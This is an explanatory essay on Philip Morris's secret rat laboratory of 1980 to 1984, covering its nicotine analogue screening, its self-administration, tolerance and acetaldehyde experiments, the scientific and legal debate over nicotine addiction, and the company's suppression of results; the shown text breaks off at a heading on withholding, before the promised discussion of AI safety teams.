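# Philip Morris's 1984 closure of its nicotine research laboratory, and what it implies for safety teams inside AI companies

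## The laboratory and the company that built it

From 1980 to 1984 Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, two researchers who studied the effects of drugs on behaviour, ran a small animal laboratory for Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, at its research centre in Richmond, Virginia. Their rats learned to press a lever that pumped nicotine into a vein, and they kept pressing it, which is a standard sign that a drug is rewarding. The company made the two men withdraw a paper on these experiments after a journal had accepted it, and on 5 April 1984 it closed the laboratory. They described these events publicly on 28 April 1994, before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Philip Morris had built the laboratory to help design a product, and that purpose affects how well the episode serves as a parallel for AI developers that dissolve or overrule their own safety teams.

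Much of the evidence comes from the company's own documents. Memos and research plans came out through lawsuits and leaks, and the Congressional Record (1995) reprints a long run of them, beginning in 1969, as an addition to testimony by Representative Henry Waxman. Some of the documents are legal rather than scientific, such as a draft in SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only. Privlog* in which the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon analysed DeNoble and Mele's studies for Philip Morris's in-house lawyers. The evidence also includes press coverage from 1994. A reporter interviewed both men for the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lab*, published that July, but Philip Morris declined to answer questions.

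The fullest account is *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, which DeNoble gave for the US government in its suit against the cigarette companies, some twenty years after the events. He testified under subpoena and without pay, as a fact witness, not an expert, though by then he made his living lecturing on addiction and no longer thought well of his old employer. The memos are better evidence of what managers wanted in 1980, but DeNoble is often the only source for what he was told in person.

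### What the company argued in court

By 1983 several families had filed wrongful-death claims against cigarette makers, and dozens more claims were on the way. The industry's defence had so far succeeded. According to the Los Angeles Times, its lawyers argued that nobody had scientific proof that smoking was dangerous, that any risks were inherent in the product and beyond the makers' control, and that smokers had seen the warning labels and accepted the risk. The lawyers could argue both that the risk was unproven and that smokers had accepted it, despite the tension between the two, because defendants may plead in the alternative. Either argument could win a case.

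Addiction was the weak point in the industry's free-choice defense, because a smoker who cannot stop has not freely chosen to continue. Landman's *Smoking is Addictive* quotes a memo of 9 September 1980 about a proposal to put the word "addictive" into cigarette warnings. In it, Paul Knopick of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, passed on a reminder from the industry's lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon that addiction was the most potent weapon a lawyer could bring to a lung cancer case. He added, "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted.'" Lawyers suing the industry later used the memo as a trial exhibit in five states, according to SourceWatch's *Untitled Tobacco Institute memo about addiction issue*.

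Philip Morris publicly denied for many years that smoking was addictive. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, an analysis of the company's internal documents, Philip Morris argued in 1994 that an addictive drug had to cause intoxication as well as withdrawal and tolerance (a falling response to the same dose), and that cigarettes do not intoxicate. Whether smoking was addictive also mattered in court. Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, sued Philip Morris and two other companies in August 1983. Jurors found Philip Morris not liable, partly because they did not believe she was addicted.

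In autumn 1969, Philip Morris's research centre prepared a presentation for the board, reprinted in the Congressional Record, that attributed the lasting cigarette habit to the pharmacological effect of smoke on the body. In 1972 William Dunn, the psychologist who later hired DeNoble, asked colleagues to think of a cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine". In a memo that appears in SourceWatch's *Philip Morris Scientist William Dunn*, he took it for granted that smoke was a drug but doubted that the company should promote it as one, because the idea would have "dangerous F.D.A. implications" if it got outside the company. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs, did not regulate cigarettes at the time.

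### Why a safer cigarette was also a danger

A less harmful cigarette made commercial sense because it could keep customers who would otherwise quit or die. But it also threatened the companies' legal defence. Once a company offered a safer design, a plaintiff could ask why it had kept selling the old one, and it would be hard to maintain that the risks were beyond the makers' control. The Los Angeles Times also describes a worry that, even if the new cigarette sold poorly, Congress or a health agency might order the companies to change their best-selling brands because someone had shown it was possible.

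Other manufacturers faced the same problem. Liggett, the maker of Chesterfield, spent more than twenty years on a catalyst meant to destroy cancer-causing compounds in smoke, then dropped it around 1979. Its former assistant research director, James Mold, testified that managers feared the new cigarette would incriminate them for having sold the others. A vice president of Brown & Williamson wrote in 1985 that the company was keeping a cigarette with less carbon monoxide ready in case the market demanded it, and that he expected no such pressure. In 1987, when R. J. Reynolds announced a nearly smokeless brand, a lawyer at Shook, Hardy & Bacon complained that it undercut the industry's long-standing claim that no alternative design existed.

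None of these cases comes from Philip Morris, and two happened after the Richmond laboratory closed. But Shook, Hardy & Bacon also represented Philip Morris, so how the firm's lawyers thought is relevant to the company even where the products are not.

### The nicotine analogue programme

Nicotine speeds up the heartbeat and narrows the blood vessels, which together raise blood pressure. Philip Morris wanted a nicotine analogue, a slightly altered molecule, that would spare the heart and vessels but keep nicotine's effect on the brain. In particular, it had to remain a reinforcer, something that makes an animal repeat the action that produced it. The company could then replace the nicotine in tobacco with the analogue.

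Even a completely successful nicotine analogue would have removed only part of the harm. A book excerpt in Salon, which relies heavily on DeNoble's recollections, attributes most deaths from smoking-related heart disease to gases in the smoke that help clog the arteries, with nicotine as another important suspect. An analogue would have done nothing about tar and cancer. It also would not have made smoking easier to give up, because the programme's chemists and psychologists were trying to preserve the effect that kept people smoking.

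In March 1980 Robert Seligman, the vice president for research, asked five colleagues what the company was getting from its outside work on nicotine receptors. The Congressional Record reprints two of the replies. In one, Jim Charles, who would soon be DeNoble's superior, hoped the work would lead to proprietary compounds and new products, perhaps in ten to fifteen years. He also called it a defensive response to critics of nicotine, without which the company could not react "if and when the pressures to change do occur". This seems similar to Brown & Williamson's reason for keeping a cigarette in reserve. The reply does not show whether Philip Morris meant to sell a safer product or only to have one ready.

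In the other reply, the chemist E. B. Sanders explained why the researchers thought the idea could work. Outside the brain, nicotine acts through receptors for acetylcholine, one of the body's own chemical messengers. If it acted through the same receptors in the brain, it would be hard to design a molecule that kept one kind of effect and lost the other. Leo Abood, a biochemist at the University of Rochester and a consultant to the company, had found that nicotine placed directly in a rat's brain produces a characteristic reaction, which he called the prostration syndrome. This reaction did not seem to depend on acetylcholine receptors, and Sanders took that as a reason to believe the programme would eventually succeed.

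The work itself passed through several hands:

- Organic chemists in Richmond made the compounds. Jeffrey Seeman's plan for 1980 was to alter each of nicotine's two rings in turn and to build "bridged" versions of the molecule, which he considered the hardest to make. (He also hoped to get an insecticide out of it.)
- The rat laboratory received the compounds as liquids in vials and checked whether they acted on the brain like nicotine. One check was Abood's prostration reaction. Another used rats trained to tell an injection of nicotine from one of salt water.
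- Abood tested promising compounds on the guinea pig ileum, a piece of intestine whose contractions served as a warning of effects on the heart and vessels.
- DeNoble's group and the chemists then went over the results together. Compounds that bound in the brain and looked harmless to the circulation went back to the rats, for tests of whether they were as rewarding as nicotine.

This account comes from DeNoble, with details added from Seeman's plan, and it may be too simple. Sanders wrote in 1980 that a laboratory in Cologne had for several years been screening the analogues for effects outside the brain, and that Abood mainly helped to interpret its results. The testing may have moved to Rochester later, or DeNoble may have seen only part of it.

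By his estimate the laboratory tested several hundred analogues. Two had the reduced effect on the circulation that the company wanted, and one of those dropped out after more tests. That left 2'-methylnicotine, which is nicotine with an extra methyl group (a carbon atom and three hydrogens) on the smaller ring. The analogue also had to be as rewarding as nicotine, and a progress report that DeNoble wrote in August 1981 confirms that he had started to test this in rats. One experiment swapped the analogue for nicotine in rats that already pressed for nicotine, and he planned to offer it to animals with no experience of either. He remembers that the rats took it as if it were nicotine, but he has not found the result in any of his old reports, so his memory is the only evidence that it met this requirement. Work on the analogues became less intense after the laboratory turned to other smoke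 components in late 1981, and it became difficult to get enough of the compounds to test.

### How Philip Morris set up the laboratory and kept it quiet

Before DeNoble came, Carolyn Levy had started the company's tests of analogues on rats, though she had no training in behavioural pharmacology, the study of how drugs change behaviour. In 1977 Dunn approved a nicotine study of hers and wrote that if the results resembled those for morphine and caffeine, "we will want to bury it", as quoted in SourceWatch's *Proposed Study by Levy*. The remark shows what he intended for one proposed study, not what he did. But Dunn also went looking for somebody to do the rat work properly.

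He telephoned DeNoble in the winter of 1979. DeNoble was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Minnesota, where he studied how animals give themselves addictive drugs, in a programme sponsored by the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), the federal agency for research on addiction. DeNoble first said no. According to Salon, he then asked for a 40 per cent raise and $700,000 for equipment, and the company doubled his salary and let him spend $2 million in the first year. The health argument also influenced him. He testified that he saw a tobacco company asking him to make its product safer, and thought the work could do some good. He started in April 1980 and later brought in Mele, a friend from graduate school. Three or four other people worked with him at any one time.

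At first DeNoble belonged to Dunn's Psychology Research Group, about a dozen people who also studied brain waves, puffing habits and the social side of smoking. Dunn reported to Thomas Osdene, the director of research, who reported to Seligman and later to Seligman's successor, Max Hausermann. In 1981 the company moved the laboratory into the biochemistry division, under Charles, who also reported to Osdene. In his testimony, DeNoble described daily talks with Dunn and Charles, meetings with Osdene probably every week, quarterly and annual reports, and a review with senior research managers about every six weeks. He also liked to recall a place with loud music and blue jeans where, as he put it in Salon, "We didn't have to answer to anybody," but his testimony is more believable because the written reports survive.

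Colleagues outside this chain were to know as little as possible. According to DeNoble, the animals arrived at night or very early in the morning, and for about two years Dunn and Osdene forbade his group to discuss the work with anyone outside the project. After that the group could give annual talks like everybody else, but only on certain subjects. One smoke component was code-named E-44. Written reports went only to directors and above, and to some executives in New York. This last rule also appears in a memo from the time, dated 1 March 1983, in which Charles recommended DeNoble for promotion and noted that the "sensitive nature" of his assignment had restricted the paperwork to directors and vice presidents. DeNoble had also signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date, unlike the others he had signed in his career.

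Secrecy of this kind does not prove that the company was hiding evidence of addiction. A firm that hopes to own a new molecule has ordinary reasons to keep quiet about it, and experiments on rats were awkward for a cigarette company whatever the results. But under these rules, most of the people who knew the results also had the power to stop the work.

Those people had ordered a set of product tests. Dunn's plan for 1980, in the Congressional Record, gave the rat work two objectives, which were to screen analogues and to learn more about nicotine's reinforcing properties. Finding out whether nicotine is addictive was not an objective. In November he wrote that the results of his whole programme might help with new or improved products, or "in the defense of the company from legislative or litigative harassment". DeNoble says that all the nicotine research was based on the assumption that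 people smoke mainly for nicotine's effect on the brain, and that he never heard anyone seriously dispute it. The views in the memos are a bit more cautious. Charles thought nicotine important but wrote that its exact role "remains to be determined", and Frank Ryan, another of Dunn's psychologists, believed that people smoke many of their cigarettes merely out of habit.

The laboratory used the lever because it had to measure how rewarding nicotine was before it could tell whether a substitute was as rewarding. Dunn's plan of January 1980 kept self-administration, in which the animal gives itself the drug, as a fallback in case a simpler test failed. But it was one of the first procedures DeNoble developed. He based it on the method he knew, which NIDA also used to judge a drug's abuse liability, the likelihood that people will take it compulsively or for its rewarding effects.

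## What the rat experiments showed about addiction

When a rat keeps pressing a lever for nicotine, the experimenter learns that nicotine is a reinforcer. Whether nicotine is addictive is a further question, and part of the answer depends on what the word means. Ordinary talk about addiction runs together several things that pharmacologists measure separately:

- Reinforcement is what the lever test measures. Rats will also press for food, so this property alone cannot make a drug addictive.
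- Tolerance, a falling response to the same dose, can develop to a drug's unpleasant effects as well as to its pleasant ones.
- Physical dependence is a bodily adaptation that shows as withdrawal symptoms when the drug stops. A patient who takes morphine for pain over several weeks can become physically dependent without ever seeking the drug compulsively.
- Addiction has no single test. Most definitions centre on use that a person finds hard to control or give up, and experts have disagreed about which of the other properties to require as well.

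At Philip Morris, DeNoble and other scientists had already written memos explaining to senior managers, who had no training in his field, that a drug can be a reinforcer in the self-administration test without being addictive. Twenty years later, he testified in court that self-administration is one of the hallmarks of a drug with abuse potential but is not sufficient on its own. He said he had designed the experiment to get a cleaner test for other compounds and to learn whether the rats pressed the lever because of what nicotine did in the brain.

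### Pressing a lever for nicotine

The experimenters operated on each rat so that a pump could deliver fluid into a vein, then put the rat in a chamber with two levers. Pressing one lever made the pump send a dose of nicotine into the blood, and pressing the other did nothing. Electronic circuits counted the presses on both. The inactive lever was a check, because a rat that was merely restless would press both about equally.

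At least three earlier papers had reported rats pressing for nicotine. According to DeNoble, those experimenters had used food to get the animals to press, which made it hard to separate the reward of nicotine from that of food. His group managed without food by infusing each dose in 3 to 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13. Speed probably matters because the effect follows the press more closely. *Self-Administration of Intravenous Nicotine in Male and Female Cigarette Smokers* similarly suggests that people may find nicotine gum less rewarding than a cigarette because it delivers the drug more slowly.

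The study used 18 rats in 24-hour sessions, though not every rat went through every condition. DeNoble considered this a large number for such work, and some of his other studies used as few as four. He used each rat as its own control, comparing the same animal under different conditions, in some cases over six months to a year. This is a good way to find out whether an effect exists, but less good for estimating what proportion of rats in general would show it.

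The rats pressed more when the pump held nicotine than when it held salt water, and they pressed the nicotine lever more than a lever that did nothing. When the experimenters gave them some nicotine without their pressing for it, they took less for themselves. This helps rule out the possibility that the rats pressed more simply because nicotine, a stimulant, made them more active. If that were the reason, the extra nicotine should have increased their pressing.

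The experimenters also varied the dose, from 64 micrograms per kilogram of body weight down to 32, 16 and 8. As the dose fell, the number of infusions first rose and then dropped. DeNoble told the court that a smaller dose made the rats press more often, which is true only at the higher doses in this range. Even there, the extra infusions did not fully make up for the smaller dose, and the rats' total intake over 24 hours fell along with the dose.

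Other drugs produce the same pattern. Jack Henningfield, a pharmacologist who overlapped with DeNoble at Minnesota and then worked at NIDA until 1996, testified for the government in the same lawsuit. In *Written Direct Examination of Jack E. Henningfield, Ph.D*, he described how animals take more drinks when the experimenter weakens the alcohol, but rarely enough to keep their intake constant. At a concentration of 0.5 per cent, they could not drink enough to keep the behaviour going.

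Another test measured how hard the rats would work for nicotine. At a dose of 32 micrograms, the experimenters raised the number of presses needed for one infusion from one to six, and the rats pressed more and got as much nicotine as before. When an infusion took more than six presses, they pressed less and got less. Henningfield, explaining how researchers run this kind of test, gave examples of ten, a hundred and a thousand presses for a dose. This gives some idea of what DeNoble meant when he called nicotine a "weak reinforcer": rats will not work as hard for it as for cocaine or amphetamine. In writing up the experiment, he and Mele called nicotine an effective reinforcer. The two descriptions are compatible, since the rats reliably pressed for nicotine but would not work very hard for it.

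### Blocking nicotine inside and outside the brain

Nicotine acts on receptors in the brain and elsewhere in the body, so lever pressing alone could not show which effect the rats were seeking. To find out, DeNoble and Mele used mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's receptors in both places, and hexamethonium, which blocks only those outside the brain.

Before some sessions, the researchers injected the rats with mecamylamine at 0.75, 1.5 or 3 milligrams per kilogram. The rats then took fewer infusions of nicotine, and fewer still at higher doses. DeNoble said more simply in court that these rats did not self-administer nicotine. Hexamethonium at 1.5 or 3 milligrams per kilogram made no difference, and neither did naloxone, which blocks the receptors for opioids such as morphine.

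Mecamylamine works both inside and outside the brain, so its result alone could not show where nicotine was acting. Together with the hexamethonium result, it rules out that the rats pressed for a faster heartbeat or some other effect outside the brain. The naloxone result also makes it unlikely that nicotine was rewarding because it activated the brain's opioid system. But these results don't exclude the possibility that mecamylamine made the rats less willing to press for any reward. Ruling that out would require showing that treated rats still press normally for something else, such as food.

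*Nicotine Acts on Cholinergic Signaling Mechanisms to Directly Modulate Choroid Plexus Function* later reported the same basic effect of mecamylamine. Rats given the drug took an average of 0.62 milligrams of nicotine per kilogram in a session, compared with 1.25 for untreated rats, with five or six animals in each group. The finding that nicotine's rewarding effect occurs in the brain also suited the analogue programme.

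The company used a prostration reaction to screen nicotine analogues. DeNoble's group traced much of this reaction to the vestibular nucleus, a part of the brain involved in balance, and DeNoble connected this with the dizziness that people often feel when they start smoking. The reaction is an effect of nicotine on the brain, but it is not evidence that nicotine is rewarding.

### Tolerance without withdrawal

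Mele designed the study of tolerance. An injection of nicotine makes a rat worse at pressing a lever for food. Mele and DeNoble injected rats repeatedly over several days and found that the same dose disrupted their performance less and less, so it took higher doses to produce the earlier effect. They concluded that the rats had partly learned to work under the influence of the drug (behavioural tolerance) and that their bodies had partly adapted to it (physiological tolerance).

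However, the rats became tolerant to an unpleasant effect rather than a pleasurable one. Frenk and Dar (2011) explain in *If the data contradict the theory, throw out the data* that a heroin user who gets less pleasure from each dose has a reason to take more, whereas someone who no longer feels sick or dizzy can take more but has no new reason to. Mele's result could therefore help explain how a new smoker gets from two cigarettes a day to twenty, but not why the smoker wants them.

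In a few experiments, the laboratory also gave rats nicotine regularly and then stopped. DeNoble saw no change in their behaviour. In the March 1983 memo recommending DeNoble for promotion, his superior Jim Charles called this DeNoble's most important finding for Philip Morris and the industry. He wrote that rats kept up their performance after abrupt withdrawal from high doses, and concluded that "nicotine does not have properties attributed to drugs which produce physical dependence".

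That conclusion was too broad. The rats had shown that stopping nicotine did not disrupt one kind of behaviour, the steady pressing of a lever for a reward. An animal can have withdrawal symptoms that do not affect its pressing, and later researchers found some by looking elsewhere:

- Adams and Cicero, in *Nitric oxide mediates mecamylamine- and naloxone-precipitated nicotine withdrawal*, set off withdrawal signs and weight loss in nicotine-dependent rats by giving them a blocking drug.
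- The rats in *A key role for the N/OFQ-NOP receptor system in modulating nicotine taking* wore nicotine patches for about a week. They lost weight while they wore them and gained it after the experimenters took them off, unlike nine untreated rats.
- For *Persistent Anhedonia After Intermittent Long-Access Nicotine Self-Administration in Rats*, a 2025 paper, researchers put electrodes in a reward pathway of the brain and measured how much stimulation the animals needed. Anhedonia is a reduced capacity for pleasure, and as the title indicates, it lasted after the rats had been taking nicotine for long periods.

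From about 1986 to 1992, Henningfield also studied human smokers for the US military, which worried about pilots who could not smoke on long missions. The smokers' attention and mental performance began to decline within a few hours of the last cigarette and were at their worst after one or two days. Some had not recovered after ten days. Nicotine gum or patches could prevent or reverse the decline. Charles was wrong to treat DeNoble's rat results as a general fact about nicotine, though DeNoble may well have been right about what his rats did.

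### Nicotine with acetaldehyde

Late in 1981 the laboratory began to look for other rewarding substances in cigarette smoke. DeNoble picked acetaldehyde, partly because smoke contains a lot of it and partly because of his earlier work on alcohol. The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, and some researchers in the 1970s thought this might be how people become addicted to alcohol, though nobody confirmed the theory. The liver breaks down most of the acetaldehyde from a drink, but inhaled acetaldehyde travels from the lungs to the heart and then to the brain without going through the liver first.

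Acetaldehyde failed the laboratory's tests for nicotine-like effects, but rats did press for it, and they pressed more for a mixture of acetaldehyde and nicotine than the experimenters had expected. The simplest prediction for a mixture is that the effects add up. If E is the number of presses beyond what a rat makes for plain fluid, then E(both) should equal E(nicotine) + E(acetaldehyde). In the laboratory's 1982 report, DeNoble wrote that at the doses he tested, neither substance alone produced more pressing than plain fluid. The predicted E(both) was therefore about zero, yet the rats kept pressing for the mixture.

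DeNoble's testimony differed slightly from the 1982 report, because he remembered low doses of nicotine alone having some effect. The report is better evidence on this point because he wrote it when he had the data. In both accounts, nicotine and acetaldehyde together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. Later work also found that acetaldehyde helps adolescent rats learn to press for nicotine.

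DeNoble presented the results at a January 1982 meeting in Richmond that several executives from New York attended. He recalled a discussion of whether the company could use the most rewarding ratio of nicotine to acetaldehyde in a product that it would sell first in South America. Osdene, the director of research, then told him that headquarters wanted to know the ratio. The laboratory's preliminary answer was one to one. DeNoble does not know whether Philip Morris ever used the finding in a cigarette.

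In mid-1982 the company's psychologist Frank Ryan compared the amounts of nicotine and acetaldehyde in existing brands with their sales. DeNoble remembered that Ryan could predict sales at "above an 80 percent level of accuracy". A note dated 28 June 1982, apparently from the meeting, reads "Data for A + N predict sales at 96% accuracy." DeNoble found this consistent with his memory, but neither his account nor the note includes Ryan's method of measuring accuracy.

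Even the higher figure would not show that acetaldehyde made cigarettes sell better. Brands that deliver more nicotine also tend to deliver more tar, with a correlation of about 0.90 according to Frenk and Dar, and probably more of most other things in smoke, so Ryan may have found only that stronger cigarettes sold well. DeNoble himself claimed only that the figures gave "anecdotal credibility" to the laboratory's work.

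The rat results are more useful than the sales figures for understanding addiction. If other substances in smoke make nicotine more rewarding, an experiment with nicotine alone will underestimate how rewarding a cigarette is.

### From rats to smokers

DeNoble testified that self-administration in rats usually predicts how rewarding people will find a drug, but that there are exceptions. Alcohol, for example, is a weak reinforcer in rats, yet many people become addicted to it. Nicotine's weakness as a reinforcer in rats is therefore poor evidence that smokers aren't addicted. But the alcohol example shows only that a weak result in rats can be misleading, and evidence from people is needed to show that the nicotine result is.

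The Israeli psychologists Frenk and Dar, among the most persistent critics of the view that nicotine is what makes smoking addictive, argue that most of the animal studies have serious flaws. Experimenters trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then switched the same lever to nicotine. They paired the infusions with lights, which rats will press for even without nicotine. Some did not control for nicotine's stimulant effect, and others left out uncooperative animals or did no statistical analysis. Frenk and Dar also cite a newer rat experiment, by Sorge and colleagues, that avoided these problems. Its rats pressed for nicotine only about three times an hour, and no more often after fifteen sessions than at the start.

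The Philip Morris experiment holds up fairly well against this list. It used no food, and the useless lever and the free infusions were reasonable checks on the stimulant effect. DeNoble does not mention whether a light came on with each infusion, or whether he left out any rats. He himself called nicotine "weak", which is close to the critics' view.

Researchers who work with nicotine today still treat it as a weak reinforcer. *GPR55 is expressed in glutamate neurons and functionally modulates drug taking*, from 2024, describes it as weak compared with cocaine, and its experiments used rats bred to prefer alcohol because such rats take to nicotine more readily. In the 2025 study of anhedonia, the researchers still spent ten days teaching rats to press for food before giving them nicotine, though they let the rats eat freely afterwards.

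#### The human experiments

Frenk and Dar put more weight on the evidence from people. In 2004 they reviewed the laboratory studies that had offered smokers nicotine in a form other than tobacco, and concluded that none had shown that smokers preferred nicotine to a placebo. In one study, smokers who had abstained from cigarettes chose a nicotine nasal spray and a placebo spray equally often, while those who had not abstained chose the placebo 70 per cent of the time.

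The spray study came from the laboratory of Kenneth Perkins, who objected to the review. In *Response to Dar and Frenk (2004), "Do smokers self-administer pure nicotine?"*, Perkins (2004) pointed out that nobody had tested "pure nicotine", only nicotine in unfamiliar products that also contain other substances. This objection is important because a nasal spray burns, and gum tastes bad and works slowly, so a smoker might reject either one and still want the nicotine in a cigarette.

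Nicotine injected into a vein avoids most of these difficulties, and several studies have reported that smokers will take it. Frenk and Dar reject these studies because some used people with a history of illegal drug use, some had no statistical analysis, and one did not control well enough for what the smokers expected. These are fair questions about method, but Frenk and Dar also quote one of the researchers as admitting, in 2004, that nobody had clearly shown that people take intravenous nicotine more than a placebo. They cite the first page of *Nicotine serves as an effective reinforcer of intravenous drug-taking behavior in human cigarette smokers* for this remark, so the researcher was probably describing the earlier research, which the new study was meant to improve on.

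Their best evidence comes from cigarettes with almost no nicotine. Smokers readily smoke them, and in several experiments these cigarettes relieved craving about as well as ordinary ones. In one experiment, smokers who had abstained for twelve hours overwhelmingly chose puffs of this smoke over intravenous nicotine. That choice would be hard to explain if smokers wanted only nicotine.

Frenk and Dar also cite a trial in which people with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, wore nicotine patches for six weeks. Some had never smoked and others had quit. None reported smoking or craving a cigarette in the twelve weeks after the trial. This is surprising if nicotine alone quickly creates physical dependence, as it seems to do in rats. The trial is weaker evidence about reward, because the patches supplied only about a third of the nicotine a heavy smoker gets. They also supplied it steadily,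 so there was no act like lighting a cigarette for the nicotine to reinforce.

The critics make a similar argument about withdrawal. Religious Jews who smoke on weekdays but abstain on the Sabbath report no craving on Saturday morning, and flight attendants crave a cigarette more as landing approaches, no matter how long they have gone without one. Craving evidently depends a good deal on when people expect to smoke. Frenk and Dar think expectation may also explain why nicotine patches and gum help, since smokers who believe they are getting nicotine do better whether or not they are. This explanation fits less well with Henningfield's military research, in which nicotine restored performance on tests of attention and memory, though a smoker's beliefs could affect test results too.

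#### Who paid the critics

In 2004 Frenk and Dar disclosed fees from lawyers working with tobacco companies. In 2011 they disclosed that both had taken consulting fees from Imperial Tobacco, but stated that only academic funds had paid for their research. *Another mirror shattered?* (Edwards, Babor and colleagues, 2002), an editorial in *Addiction*, raised the suspicion that the industry had been involved in a book claiming that nicotine is not addictive. The book was presumably Frenk and Dar's *A Critique of Nicotine Addiction* (2000).

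Other critics were industry employees. Robinson and Pritchard worked for R. J. Reynolds when they attacked the evidence for nicotine addiction in *The role of nicotine in tobacco use* (1992). On the other side, Henningfield has had a financial interest in medicine for tobacco dependence and has testified against the cigarette companies. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims more carefully, but they do not show that any particular experiment was wrong. The results with low-nicotine cigarettes, for instance, came largely from researchers other than Frenk and Dar.

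#### What later research suggests

A newer explanation may account for much of the evidence on both sides. Nicotine is somewhat rewarding itself, but it also seems to make other things more rewarding, especially signals that an animal has learned to associate with a reward. In *Nicotine's enhancing effects on responding* (2010), eight rats pressed more for such signals when they had received nicotine. Mecamylamine reduced this effect and hexamethonium did not. DeNoble and Mele had found the same pattern, which again suggests that nicotine acts in the brain. According to *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior* (2025), nicotine also increases the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning, in response to such signals.

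For a smoker, the signals would include the taste of smoke and the feeling of it in the throat. If years of nicotine have made these more attractive, that could explain why smoke with little nicotine can satisfy a craving for a while, and why rats with only a lever and a nicotine drip do not work very hard. Experiments on nicotine alone would then be a poor guide to the strength of a smoking habit.

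DeNoble's rats took less nicotine after mecamylamine blocked its effects, but Pomerleau, Pomerleau and Majchrzak (1987), in *Mecamylamine pretreatment increases subsequent nicotine self-administration*, found that smokers took in more. One possible reason is that a partial block works like a smaller dose. DeNoble's rats pressed the lever more when he reduced the dose moderately and gave up when he reduced it a lot, and a smoker may likewise puff harder to overcome a weak block. Frenk and Dar suggest instead that mecamylamine dulls the feeling of smoke in the airways and that smokers try to get it back. Liu, Caggiula and colleagues (2006), in *Mecamylamine Attenuates Cue-Induced Reinstatement of Nicotine-Seeking Behavior in Rats*, note that the drug may reduce smoking in people who are trying to quit, so whether it raises or lowers nicotine intake probably depends on the circumstances.

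Scientists still disagree about how much of the smoking habit is due to nicotine alone, but that disagreement does little to help a cigarette company. Frenk and Dar's 2011 commentary disputes the claim that nicotine is the drug that causes addiction. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that cigarettes are easy to give up, because they deliver nicotine, acetaldehyde and the familiar taste together.

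### What "not addictive" could mean between 1964 and 1988

In 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General published a report that linked smoking to lung cancer, but the committee called smoking a "habituation" and not an addiction. Mars and Ling (2008) traced these terms to definitions that the World Health Organization (WHO) had adopted in 1957. Under those definitions, addiction meant intoxication, an overpowering desire for the drug, a tendency to increase the dose, psychological and physical dependence, and harm to both the user and society. A habituation involved a desire for the drug but no compulsion, intoxication, tolerance or physical withdrawal.

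The WHO had practical reasons for drawing the line there. Addictive drugs came under international controls, while habit-forming ones needed only national controls and warnings. The WHO based its idea of addiction on alcohol and opiates, which both intoxicate and cause dramatic withdrawal. In 1964 it replaced the two categories with a single term, "dependence", which required neither intoxication nor tolerance. The Surgeon General's committee had finished its text in mid-1963, before the WHO's experts met to make the change.

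Maurice Seevers, a respected pharmacologist, sat on both bodies. He was a consultant to the American Tobacco Company and gave up the position while he served the Surgeon General, intending to resume it afterwards. Charles LeMaistre, another member of the committee, told Mars that most of his colleagues thought smoking was addictive but that Seevers persuaded them to keep to the WHO's definitions. Yet in 1962 Seevers had written that the terms "habituation" and "addiction" were "beyond salvage".

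This does not prove that Seevers was protecting the industry, though it looks bad for him. The American Cancer Society had nominated him, and nobody knows whether he realised that the WHO was about to change its terms. The committee had other reasons to avoid the word "addiction". About four in ten Americans smoked, as did several committee members, and psychiatrists of the time associated addiction with serious personality defects. The committee also wrote that the term "habituation" carried "no implication that the habit may be broken easily".

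Medical opinion shifted well before the next Surgeon General's report on the subject. The WHO included tobacco dependence in its list of diseases in 1977, and the American Psychiatric Association followed with its new manual in 1980. According to *Tobacco industry influence on the definition of tobacco related disorders*, the industry and its allies lobbied for a narrower definition, and tobacco companies hired two psychiatry professors to organise a conference on the controversies over the manual. Also in 1980, researchers reported that nicotine binds to specific places in the brain.

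The change became official in the US with the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (1988), which cited the recent growth in research as the reason for a full review. It concluded that tobacco is addicting, that nicotine is the drug responsible, and that the processes involved resemble those in heroin and cocaine addiction. By this time "addiction" and "dependence" meant the same thing, and a drug did not have to intoxicate its users to count as addictive.

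During the rat experiments of 1980 to 1984, the Surgeon General's old label still stood, though much of the medical profession had dropped it. A Philip Morris scientist who said in 1983 that nicotine was not addictive could have meant that it does not intoxicate. That was true, and it mattered under the 1957 definition, which the WHO had abandoned in 1964. He could also have meant, as Charles did, that rats showed no withdrawal. But he would have had trouble calling smoking a mere habituation in the old sense, because that category excluded tolerance, which Mele had found in the company's own laboratory.

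He could not honestly have meant that smokers find it easy to stop, which is how many people would have understood him. Even the 1964 committee had warned against that reading. Later industry witnesses avoided that implication by admitting that quitting was hard but denying that this amounted to addiction. Sharon Boyse of British American Tobacco compared smoking to eating cakes and chocolate, which dieters also find very difficult to give up.

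In October 1999 Philip Morris publicly accepted that smoking is addictive. Mars and Ling found no major scientific discovery that would explain the timing. Richard Carchman, the company's former vice president of research, answered "Nothing" when a lawyer asked him what had changed scientifically about the addictiveness of smoking between 1994 and 2000.

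## Withholding results: the papers that were not published

Withholding means keeping an existing result from people outside the organization that produced it. Philip Morris did this with several studies from the rat laboratory. Companies also hold results back for reasons that few scientists would object to, and each of these reasons has a rough test:

- A trade secret is valuable to competitors. The test is whether a rival could use the result to make or improve a product.
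- A delay for a patent is temporary. An inventor who publishes too early can lose the patent, so the company holds the paper until it has filed. The test is whether anyone intends to file, and whether the paper comes out afterwards.
- A rejection on scientific grounds rests on a fault that a reviewer can name. The test is whether the objection disappears once the authors have fixed the fault.

If none of these applies, the company may simply dislike the finding. The test is whether it would have released the opposite result from the same experiment. Usually nobody can check this, because an experiment only comes out one way. But at Philip Morris, a manager wrote down what he would want for either result before the experiment began.

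### Dunn's plan for an unwelcome result

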